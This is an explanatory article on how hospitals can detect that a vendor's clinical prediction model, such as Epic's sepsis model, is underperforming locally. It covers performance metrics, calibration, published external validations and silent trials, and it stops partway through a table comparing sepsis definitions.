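# How a hospital can detect that a vendor's AI model is failing at its own site

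## What a hospital can see of a model it has bought

Clinical prediction models are programs that use a patient's hospital records to calculate a number, such as the chance that the patient will develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), will suddenly deteriorate, or has a bleed that shows on a scan. Some hospitals build their own, but more use a *vendor model*, which an outside company builds and controls. The buyer cannot inspect its code, training data or weights (the numbers the model learned from that data). The vendor has normally tested the model, but on other hospitals' patients. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the model on its own patients, has to check whether it works as well for them, mostly without access to its internal workings.

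A hospital might run a sepsis model inside its electronic health record, the software in which staff keep notes, orders and laboratory results. Every 15 minutes, the model reads each inpatient's latest vital signs and blood results and produces a new *score*. When the score reaches the *threshold*, a cut-off the hospital has chosen, the software sends a nurse an *alert*. A patient who stays four days receives 384 scores. Later, a reviewer or a rule applied to the chart determines whether the patient had sepsis. That recorded answer is the *label*, which the hospital needs to judge whether the scores were any good.

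### What the hospital holds and what it lacks

After a few months, the hospital has its patients' records and outcomes, such as transfers to intensive care, antibiotics, blood cultures, deaths and discharge diagnoses. It also has the model's scores and alerts, with their times, if someone arranged to save them. The vendor may have supplied a fact sheet.

In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department (HHS), certifies health software. HHS (2023) announced a requirement for fact sheets on predictive tools in certified software, which it said supported care at more than 96% of hospitals. The requirement began in January 2025 and covered 31 items. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they included: who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and known risks,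 the data it learned from, how well it performed in validation, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. ONC withdrew the requirement in October 2026. Under its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the changes take effect 60 days after publication, in late December, and the rest on January 1, 2027. Vendors may still supply a fact sheet, and a hospital can ask for one in the contract, but certification will no longer require it.

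Even a complete fact sheet only describes the training data. The hospital does not get the data or the model's weights, and it often gets no notice when the vendor changes something. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Statement of Record for Senate HELP Committee Hearing on AI* says the "black box" nature of many systems makes it harder for hospitals to identify flaws in them. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that the share of hospitals unsure even of who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024.

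Access to a model comes in degrees. The vendor has the most because it holds the code, weights and training data. Somebody with *query access* has none of these but can submit data for any patient, real or invented, then change one value, such as the heart rate, and see how the score changes. Somebody with *outcome-only access* sees the outputs and what later happened to the patients, but doesn't see the inputs and can't query the model freely. Our hospital has slightly more than outcome-only access. It owns the records from which the model draws its inputs, but it may not know exactly which values the model used at 03:15 or how it handled a missing blood result. These gaps matter more for explaining wrong alerts, which takes far more access than counting them.

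### Counting right and wrong alerts

Suppose the hospital reviews 10,000 past stays, 400 of which involved sepsis. It counts a stay as flagged if any score during that stay reached the threshold.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 1,632 | 1,872 |
| Not flagged | 160 | 7,968 | 8,128 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 240 of 400, or 60%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 7,968 of 9,600, or 83%. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, here 240 of 1,872, or about 13%, so a nurse who answers these alerts will find sepsis in about one in eight.

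Accuracy, the share of all stays that the model got right, is a poor guide here. This model's accuracy is 82%, while a model that never sent an alert would score 96%. The table counts stays, and counting individual 15-minute scores instead would give quite different percentages for the same model. A hospital can therefore compare its figure with the vendor's only if both organizations counted the same thing.

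PPV depends heavily on how common the event is. Write *r* for the event rate; then

PPV = (sensitivity × *r*) / (sensitivity × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*)).

If sensitivity stays at 60% and specificity at 83% and only *r* changes, PPV is about 7% at an event rate of 2%, 13% at 4% (as in the table), 23% at 8% and 78% at 50%. *ESR Essentials* (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025), a guide to performance measures for radiologists, notes that studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly have a disease prevalence of around 50%, mainly to keep the sample size down. A vendor could therefore report a PPV of 78% and a hospital measure 13% without the model having become any worse at telling patients apart, so a drop in PPV alone is weak evidence of failure.

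A model's sensitivity and specificity can differ between hospitals. Klontzas and colleagues treat them as properties of the test, independent of prevalence, which is arithmetically correct because sensitivity is calculated only from cases and specificity only from non-cases. But if the local cases are milder or earlier than the vendor's, a smaller share of them will reach the model's threshold and sensitivity will fall.

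### Ranking and calibration

The figures so far each apply to a single threshold. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a vendor's update halved every score, the AUROC would stay the same, but a hospital that kept its old threshold would lose most of its alerts.

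A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks agree with observed event rates. *Calibration* (2019), a methodological article in BMC Medicine, shows why this needs a separate check. In a validation on 2 million British patients, two formulas for ten-year cardiovascular risk had almost the same AUROC, 0.771 and 0.776, but the one with the higher AUROC overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other selected 110.

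The simplest check on calibration is the *O/E ratio*, the number of observed events divided by the number the model predicted. The predicted number is the sum of the model's predicted risks, one per stay. If the sepsis model's risks add up to 800 and 400 patients develop sepsis, O/E is 0.5 and the model predicted twice as many cases as occurred. A ratio above 1 means the model predicts too few. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* reports an audit of a vendor's end-of-life score that found ratios of 2.5 and 3.0 in two hospital settings. The label was whether a clinician would be surprised if the patient died, not whether the patient died, so the ratios largely measure agreement with clinicians.

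An O/E of 1 can still hide errors that cancel out, with risks too high for some patients and too low for others. To catch these, statisticians relate observed to predicted risk on the log-odds scale, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)):

logit(observed risk) = *a* + *b* × logit(predicted risk).

The *calibration slope* is *b*, and its target is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. If the slope is 0.63 and *a* is 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of about 80%, and patients with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of about 20%. The *calibration intercept* is the value of *a* with *b* fixed at 1, and its target is 0. A negative intercept means the model overestimates risk in general. With an intercept of −1.04, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to an actual risk of 26%.

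Those two values come from a real case in *Calibration*. A model for blocked coronary arteries, developed at 18 European and American centres where 31% of patients had the disease, had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 when researchers tried it in Innsbruck. Oddly, the disease was more common in Innsbruck, at 44%, and the model still overestimated it. So a hospital cannot work out the direction of the error just by comparing its own event rate with the vendor's. It has to compare predictions with outcomes, patient by patient. (It also needs the score to be a probability. If the score is only a ranking from 0 to 100, the O/E ratio, intercept and slope mean nothing until someone has translated scores into risks.)

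### Two ways for a site to differ

*Case-mix shift* means that a hospital's mix of patients changes while the risk for each kind of patient stays the same. A hospital that opens a cancer ward will see more patients with weak immune systems, and so more sepsis, though each of these patients is no more likely to develop it than before.

*Outcome shift* means that patients with the same recorded features now have a different risk. If a new protocol prevents half of the infections that used to follow a certain operation, a chart that once indicated a 20% risk of infection may now indicate a 10% risk.

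A model whose predictions were right for every kind of patient would stay calibrated through a case-mix shift, although its alert rate and PPV would move. An outcome shift would make its scores wrong. In practice the two shifts are harder to tell apart, because no model is right for every kind of patient (*Calibration* calls that standard "utopic"), and a case-mix shift towards patients for whom its predictions were always poor will also worsen its calibration. *Calibration* also warns that a model's predictors often explain only part of the difference between hospitals. The unexplained part looks like outcome shift to the deployer.

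### How many hospitals check

In 2024, 79% of US hospitals that used predictive AI evaluated or monitored at least a few of their models after implementation, and 58% did so for all or most of them. Another 18% answered "don't know", and only about 3% said they did none. These figures come from the American Hospital Association's survey of hospital information technology, in a breakdown that ONC published in September 2025. Huang and colleagues' paper gives the 58% figure as 58.1%, drawn from the same survey. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reports 58.1% as the share of hospitals that did any such monitoring, but it is the share that monitored all or most of their models.

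Taken at face value, the headline figure is too pessimistic, but the more favorable one also deserves some suspicion. The question treated "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring" as a single item, so one look at the data a year after installation counted the same as a monthly review. One person answered for each hospital, typically the chief information officer, and 51% of hospitals responded. The average also hides a wide gap, with 62% of hospitals in larger systems checking all or most of their models, compared with 38% of independent hospitals.

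Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed the newer 2025 round of the national survey. They report on adoption, uses and suppliers, but give no monitoring rate. Of the hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from the company that supplies their record software.

For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States, all with experience of or an interest in AI. The most common monitoring method was to review old cases by hand and compare the model's output with the radiologist's report. Automated and statistical methods were much rarer, and most of the projects discussed had not yet reached full clinical use.

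### Whose job it is

Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 clinicians, informaticists, computer scientists and legal experts for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. Nearly all of them knew that models degrade. Most could describe a specific failure, and in nearly every case someone had found it by chance or in an ad hoc check. One recalled a hospital laboratory system (not an AI model) that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher remarked that the data made no sense. The sample is small and leans towards academic centres, and the accounts include only what people chose to tell, so the study cannot show how common such episodes are, but it is more useful for understanding why nobody catches them sooner.

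Everyone had a reason to think that checking deployed models was somebody else's job. A machine-learning researcher doubted that it was a researcher's role, and another said the IT department was too busy "keeping the lights on". That leaves the doctor at the bedside, and a legal expert compared relying on the doctor to taking a whole football team off the field except the goalkeeper. A single nurse or doctor is also unlikely to notice a pattern, because a few odd scores spread over a year and several colleagues will each look like a one-off. Owens and colleagues add that institutions are not always liable for harms they didn't know about, which weakens their incentive to look.

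Duties outside the hospital are just as scattered. Conteh and colleagues write that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI that counts as a medical device before it goes on sale, ONC certifies record software, and the Medicare agency has influence through its payment and quality rules. No agency follows a model through its whole life. Medical device vendors are legally required to monitor their products after sale, but the radiologists in Chow and colleagues' study said that vendors could not always do so meaningfully or explain how a customer should. Slow approval of data sharing was part of the trouble. The vendor keeps the model but lacks the labels, which the hospital has.

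In ONC's survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one body was accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. ONC likens this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check the same models. A reader of the interviews may suspect that when four bodies are accountable, it can easily happen that none of them takes responsibility in practice.

One of Owens and colleagues' interviewees preferred the hospital laboratory as an example. US rules require a laboratory to validate even an FDA-approved test on its own premises, undergo inspection, and appoint a director who is responsible for the results. Prediction models have no equivalent rules. The closest equivalent is a certification in the responsible use of AI that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched in June 2026. Its standards include monitoring and validating safety performance,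 according to HIT Consultant (2026).

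## What independent tests of vendor models have found

Epic Systems sells the record software that many US hospitals use. It held 41.3% of the inpatient market in 2025, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). The company also trains prediction models on data from a small number of hospitals and offers them to its other customers. It released one such model, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it without adequate evaluation, according to University of Michigan researchers who published a test of it in 2021.

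### The first Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

The Michigan researchers collected the scores that Epic's sepsis model had produced for 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's information sheet.

They also counted alerts at a threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended. The model flagged 6,971 stays (18% of the total) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, which gave it a positive predictive value of 12%. That count overstates the model's benefit, because all but 183 of those patients got their antibiotics on time anyway. Staff would have had to look at 38 flagged patients to find one with sepsis whose treatment was late.

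Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation. Epic counted a patient as a sepsis case if the hospital billed for sepsis, but billing habits differ between hospitals and even between departments. It also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Singh's team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

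The timing of the score matters because the first version of the model took antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspected sepsis at 14:00 and started antibiotics, the score could jump at 14:15, and an evaluation that counted this later score would credit the model with the doctor's own suspicion. Singh said the two sides differed over what sepsis is and when it begins, and he did not call Epic's analysis wrong. But hospitals buy such a model to identify patients before doctors do, and the Michigan test comes closer to measuring that.

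Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. Each hospital had to tune the threshold before going live. Epic also said that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

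The choice of threshold does not explain the poor AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above 67%. Epic's point about the 183 patients is fair, but its statement did not mention that the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays to find them.

### One model in nine hospitals

A single academic hospital may not be a representative place to test a sepsis model. A second group, from Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University and Washington University, tested the same version on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022. According to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, multiple illnesses in the same patient, and cancer were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis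 is hard to distinguish from the other problems very sick patients have.

Patel and colleagues obtained each hospital's figures from the researchers. The AUROC ranged from 0.54, hardly better than guessing, to 0.72. The two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates (about 12% of encounters) had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56, and the two with the lowest (4.0% and 4.8%) both had 0.72. But among the hospitals in between, one with a rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of 0.60 and another with a rate of 8.2% had 0.70, so a hospital could not have worked out its own AUROC from its sepsis rate.

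The spread among the nine hospitals is harder to dismiss than the gap at Michigan. One team applied the same method to the same model at every hospital, so a disagreement with the vendor over definitions does not explain the spread, although staff at the hospitals may have recorded care differently.

### The pooled results for Epic's models

Patel and colleagues, most of them at Northwell Health in New York, searched for every outside test of an Epic model published between January 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, and pooled the AUROCs for the five models with more than one study.

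| Epic model | Studies | Pooled AUROC (95% interval) | Epic's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 7 | 0.79 (0.76–0.80) | 0.80 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 3 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | 0.76–0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care | 3 | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) | 0.77 |

Every pooled figure is below Epic's, but by very different amounts. For deterioration the difference is negligible. Patel and colleagues list readmission among the three models whose results fell short of Epic's reported range, yet the gap is 0.03, and the two intervals meet at 0.73 once rounded. The sepsis and end-of-life models are the clear disappointments. (Two further models had one study each and did well, with 0.84 for predicting admission from the emergency department and 0.89 for death in intensive care.)

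The evidence behind the sepsis figure is also more limited than "three studies and 922,754 patients" implies. Nine of its eleven results come from the nine-hospital study and the other two from Michigan. The pooled 0.65 is close to the plain average of the eleven. The tests it leaves out include *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which was conducted in two Texas county emergency departments. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published results for version 1 range more widely, from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83.

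An average is not very informative when results differ this much. Patel and colleagues found that *I*², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, was at least 93% for all five models. These values are high partly because each site had tens of thousands of patients, which leaves so little variation due to chance that even modest real differences push *I*² towards 100%. The ranges of results, 0.54 to 0.72 for sepsis and 0.63 to 0.85 for deterioration, are more useful.

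Independent tests also show that the same cut-off can perform very differently in two places. At a cut-off of 45, the end-of-life model had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 70% among Stanford patients with metastatic cancer. Among people over 65 in the southeastern United States, its sensitivity was 23% and its specificity was 98%. The cancer patients were far more likely to die within the year, so a much larger share of them scored above 45, both among those who died and among those who survived.

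An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget, in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the studies mostly covered the company's first-generation models. The spokesperson said the current sepsis model has built-in tools for adapting it to each site and that researchers had validated it at four health systems. Epic is right about the sepsis studies, since all three tested version 1. The objection is less reassuring to buyers because more than 100 organizations were still using that version as of August 2025.

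### Version 2 at four health systems

That count comes from the validation Epic was citing, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh worked on both this study and the 2021 Michigan study. Epic released version 2 in 2022, and by August 2025 it was running in 95 organizations with 731 hospitals. It replaces the original regression formula with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. A hospital can also fine-tune the model by adjusting its parameters on data from the hospital's own past patients.

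The researchers followed 227,091 encounters (emergency visits and hospital stays) at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland, starting at each site when version 2 went live. Version 1 kept running in the background, so both models scored the same patients. The researchers identified sepsis using Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and a worsening of at least two points on a standard scale of organ function. They counted an infection as suspected if staff had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics around the same time. They discarded scores from after sepsis began and found the threshold at each site at which the model caught 60% of cases.

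| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

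Epic had told the researchers in a video meeting that its own tests at three sites gave results of 0.83 to 0.86. That range was about right for the four sites as a group, but only Oregon fell within it. Michigan was just below it, and the other two were well above.

Version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold, and the gap between the best and worst sites narrowed from 0.19 to 0.10. The results don't show how much of this came from the new method and how much from fine-tuning, because all four health systems had fine-tuned version 2 before switching it on. Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on the model without fine-tuning.

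The row of thresholds is the most important one for a buyer. On a scale of 0 to 100, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and nothing on the screen would have shown the problem. Emory's nurses would have received many more alerts at Michigan's threshold.

Taking the last row into account lowers the sensitivity. Epic advises against using version 2 in a patient's first hour until a complete blood count is back, because its scores are erratic before then. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of all sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all sepsis cases there. The same calculation gives 48% at MetroHealth, 51% in Oregon and 54% at Emory.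 The exclusion is reasonable for testing the model, because nobody could have warned much earlier about a patient who arrives with sepsis. But a manager who wants to know what share of the hospital's sepsis patients will trigger a useful alert needs the lower figure.

The definition of a correct alert matters even more. The figures in the table count each encounter once, as flagged or not. Wong and colleagues also judged every score separately, counting a high score as correct only if sepsis began within the next four hours. By that measure, the PPV at the same thresholds was 2% to 4%, and staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts for each sepsis case. With a 12-hour limit, they would have to evaluate 21 to 35. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours would considerably reduce the total, but the remaining alerts would be no more accurate.

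When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis (an order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test), version 2's AUROC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90. Version 1 did not keep its accuracy as well. In the cases version 2 caught, it was ahead of the clinicians by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site.

Wong and colleagues think the model did much better at MetroHealth and Emory because it is better at detecting sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that develops in the hospital. At Emory, 71.5% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and at MetroHealth 60.3%, compared with 38.9% at Michigan. Michigan's and Oregon's data each came from one large referral hospital, with sicker patients and longer stays. That fits what the nine-hospital study found for version 1. But with only four sites, almost any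 trait that separates these two from the other two could seem to explain the difference.

All these numbers are less reliable because the alerts were live, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the label depends on. Wong and colleagues expect the effect to be limited because they found sepsis rates in line with earlier years at all four sites, and because version 2 had replaced an alert that staff already knew.

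### Imaging tools and a pediatric model

Published tests of products other than Epic's are more scattered, and some of the most striking results need the most careful interpretation. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared the output of an FDA-cleared lung-nodule tool in use at Massachusetts General Hospital with radiologists' reports on 650 consecutive scans. The tool and the reports agreed fully on 104 scans (16.0%), disagreed on minor points in 206 (31.7%), and disagreed about a nodule that could affect the patient's care in 340 (52.3%). Just over half of those 340 were errors of detection, and the rest concerned the nodule's size, density or lobe. A senior radiologist reviewed the disagreements and sided with the original report in all but two.

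A single error about one nodule was enough to mark an entire scan as discordant, so the 52.3% figure does not mean the tool was wrong about half of all nodules. The design also gives no sensitivity or specificity to compare with a vendor's. The reference standard was the radiologists' own reports, and they had seen the tool's output while writing them. That would tend to increase agreement, so the real disagreement could be greater. However, Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues define a nodule that matters as generally 6 mm or larger, and two of their printed examples of serious disagreement are missed nodules of 4 mm and 2 mm. If they counted misses of such small nodules throughout, 52.3% is too high. The study gives a hospital good reason to check such a tool, but it does not provide a good estimate of how often the tool fails.

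A vendor's model did much better in a test at Guy's and St Thomas', a large NHS trust in London. In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues (2025) ran Aidoc's software on 5,042 chest scans that doctors had ordered for reasons other than pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung's arteries. The software flagged 93 scans as showing an embolism, and radiologists confirmed a clot in 81 of them, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 87.1%. The original reports had missed 11 of those clots.

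The sensitivity of 96.4% is far less certain. The radiologists had time to review only 106 usable scans from those the software had not flagged, and they found three missed clots. Ambrogio and colleagues then assumed that the remaining 4,800 or so contained none, which means the software detected 81 of 84 clots. But three in 106 is 2.8%, and the same rate across all the unflagged scans would mean about 140 missed clots and a sensitivity of around 37%. That estimate is also unreliable, because it rests on only three cases and implies that more than 4% of the patients had a clot, while most earlier studies found between 1.3% and 2.6%. If 2.6% of the patients had a clot, sensitivity would be about 62%. The trust learned that it could rely on the software's positive results, but rather little about how often the software missed a clot.

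It also found that specificity differed between scanners, at 99.9% on one Siemens model and 99.4% on another. That means about one false alarm per thousand clear scans on the first and six on the second.

Equipment mattered in breast screening too. In the UK, two people read each mammogram, and further readers arbitrate when they disagree (at some centres they review every recall). Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with Google's AI for 45,602 women at two London screening centres. After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. (The sensitivities are low because the researchers also counted cancers that came to light up to 39 months later.)

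Although the overall result was even, the AI arm did better than the human readers on images from Hologic machines and worse on images from Siemens machines. Siemens images made up only 0.9% of the AI's training data, while 16% of the machines in the national programme are Siemens. This plausibly explains the shortfall on Siemens images, but the evidence is thin because the group included only 35 women with cancer, and the shortfall of 5.7 percentage points amounts to two of them. Warren and colleagues call for checks by manufacturer and for monitoring after equipment changes, citing a case in which an X-ray maker's software upgrade altered an AI's results. The test was not fully independent, since several of the authors work for Google.

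Care may improve even when a model predicts less well than its vendor reported. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) studied a model in two children's emergency departments, with 1,114 sepsis cases among 331,061 visits after it went live. The model predicted less well than the vendor had reported, but children with sepsis received their first fluids 16.7 minutes sooner than before. They also received antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Deaths within 30 days went from 45 of 741 cases (6.1%) to 52 of 1,114 (4.7%), which could be chance. The study compared care before and after the model went live over more than three years, so other changes may have sped up treatment. Its results suggest that a hospital that finds a disappointing AUROC should check treatment times and patient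 outcomes before switching the model off.

### A model that travelled well

Duke University built Sepsis Watch on data from its own patients in 2014 and 2015 and has used it since 2018. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 past encounters from 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a community system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across Summa's four emergency departments, compared with 0.882 in the first test at Duke and 0.943 on later Duke patients. The model therefore performed about as well in another state and another type of hospital, during the pandemic, as it had at Duke.

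*Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, a preprint of the study, reports a PPV between 16% and 24% with thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, about the same as for Epic's version 2. The department with the highest AUROC, an emergency department with no hospital attached, had the lowest PPV, probably because sepsis was rarer there. Similarly, MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four systems but only the third-highest PPV.

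This result is less comparable with the others than it looks, for two reasons. The test covered only the first 36 hours after arrival at an emergency department, when version 2 of Epic's model also seems to perform best. The people who ran it also included Sepsis Watch's developers at Duke and three employees of the company Cohere Med. A developer has less reason than a customer to publish a failure, although their methods are public and nothing in them looks slanted.

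### How far the evidence can be trusted

Patel and colleagues expect publication bias to make models look better than they are, because researchers are less likely to publish a poor result or to report an AUROC for it. Their own review left out conference abstracts and papers without an AUROC, which could have the same effect. Publication bias may also make models look worse, because a poor result for a product used in hundreds of hospitals is more newsworthy than a finding that it works about as advertised at one of them. Nobody has measured either effect for these models.

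The choice of test sites probably matters more. Hospitals that publish validations tend to be academic ones with researchers on staff, and Epic's sepsis model has done worst at those hospitals. Michigan alone supplied two of the eleven results behind the pooled AUROC of 0.65, and it had the lowest AUROC of the four systems that tested version 2. The model might well do better at a small community hospital than the literature suggests, but there is little published evidence from such hospitals.

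Differing definitions weaken any comparison between figures from different studies, including most comparisons with a vendor's figure. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a study of version 2, examines this problem. Comparisons within a single study largely avoid it and are the strongest evidence available. With the same label and method, the AUROC of version 1 of the sepsis model varied by 0.18 across nine hospitals, and that of version 2 varied by 0.10 across four systems. Differences that large make a vendor's average a poor predictor of performance for any one customer. There is weaker evidence that vendor models generally perform worse than advertised. Version 1 of the sepsis model and the end-of-life model did, but the deterioration model roughly matched its advertised figure, and version 2 of the sepsis model exceeded its own at two of the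 four systems.

On calibration there is much less to go on. Most of the studies that Patel and colleagues gathered did not report it.

Fine-tuning may be the best remedy for the differences between sites, but it is easier for large hospitals because Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. Michigan sees about that many in four months, while a hospital with a tenth of the volume would need more than three years. By then, the oldest records would no longer reflect the hospital's current patients and practices.

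## Testing the model on local patients before it goes live

A hospital can test a vendor's model on its own patients before any nurse receives an alert. In a *silent trial*, the model scores current patients and the software stores the scores, but nobody treating the patients sees them. Some months later, the hospital compares the scores with the patients' outcomes. The model has not influenced these outcomes, but once it goes live, staff may act on its alerts and change what happens to patients.

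There are no formal guidelines for silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as AUROC and PPV, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against on-site clinicians' findings about the patients. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) calls the lack of guidance concerning. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) describe the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap in knowledge.

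The hospital first checks the inputs, then defines the outcome, decides what to count, works out how many patients it needs, and chooses a threshold. The order matters because each decision affects the numbers that come after it. The hospital should also write down in advance which result would stop the launch. Making these choices after seeing the results is risky, because the same stored scores can yield an AUROC of 0.86 or 0.62 depending on how someone counts.

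### Checking the inputs

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto built a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. In development, its AUROC was 0.90. In a silent trial in late 2020, it was 0.50, and the model flagged all 523 kidneys. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team looked for the cause. The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, so the team added age and side to the model. That raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The team then checked the image files, which were JPEGs in development and PNGs in the trial. Converting the new images to JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.84, even without age and side.

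The differences between the patients were real, and they would have made a convincing explanation if the team had stopped there. A hospital that sees a terrible AUROC should rule out a fault in the data before it blames the model. (Toronto had an advantage here, since it had built the model and could rerun it at will.)

For a model that reads the health record, most of this work is mapping, or telling the software which local field holds each input. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model has 66 inputs. Staff at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, mapped them to local fields and treated a blank oxygen field as "breathing room air". That is reasonable if nurses record oxygen only when a patient receives it. At a hospital where a blank means nobody has checked yet, the same rule would make some sick patients look healthier than they are.

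For each input, the hospital can compare the share of missing values and the range of the recorded values with what the vendor expects. The range will immediately show whether a temperature field is in Fahrenheit when it should be in Celsius. For a few dozen patients, someone should also check by hand that a value charted at a given time, such as 03:15, was available to the model at that time. Possible timing errors are a good reason to run the trial live instead of replaying old records. An archive may file a blood result under the time the blood was drawn, so a model run on old records would get the result earlier than it could in live use.

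### Deciding what counts as a case

Mass General Brigham trained version 2 on about 250,000 of its own past encounters, then ran it silently from March to August 2024. It evaluated the scores from 198,494 encounters against each of three definitions of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports the results.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | AUPRC |
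|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Medicare quality reporting | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 |

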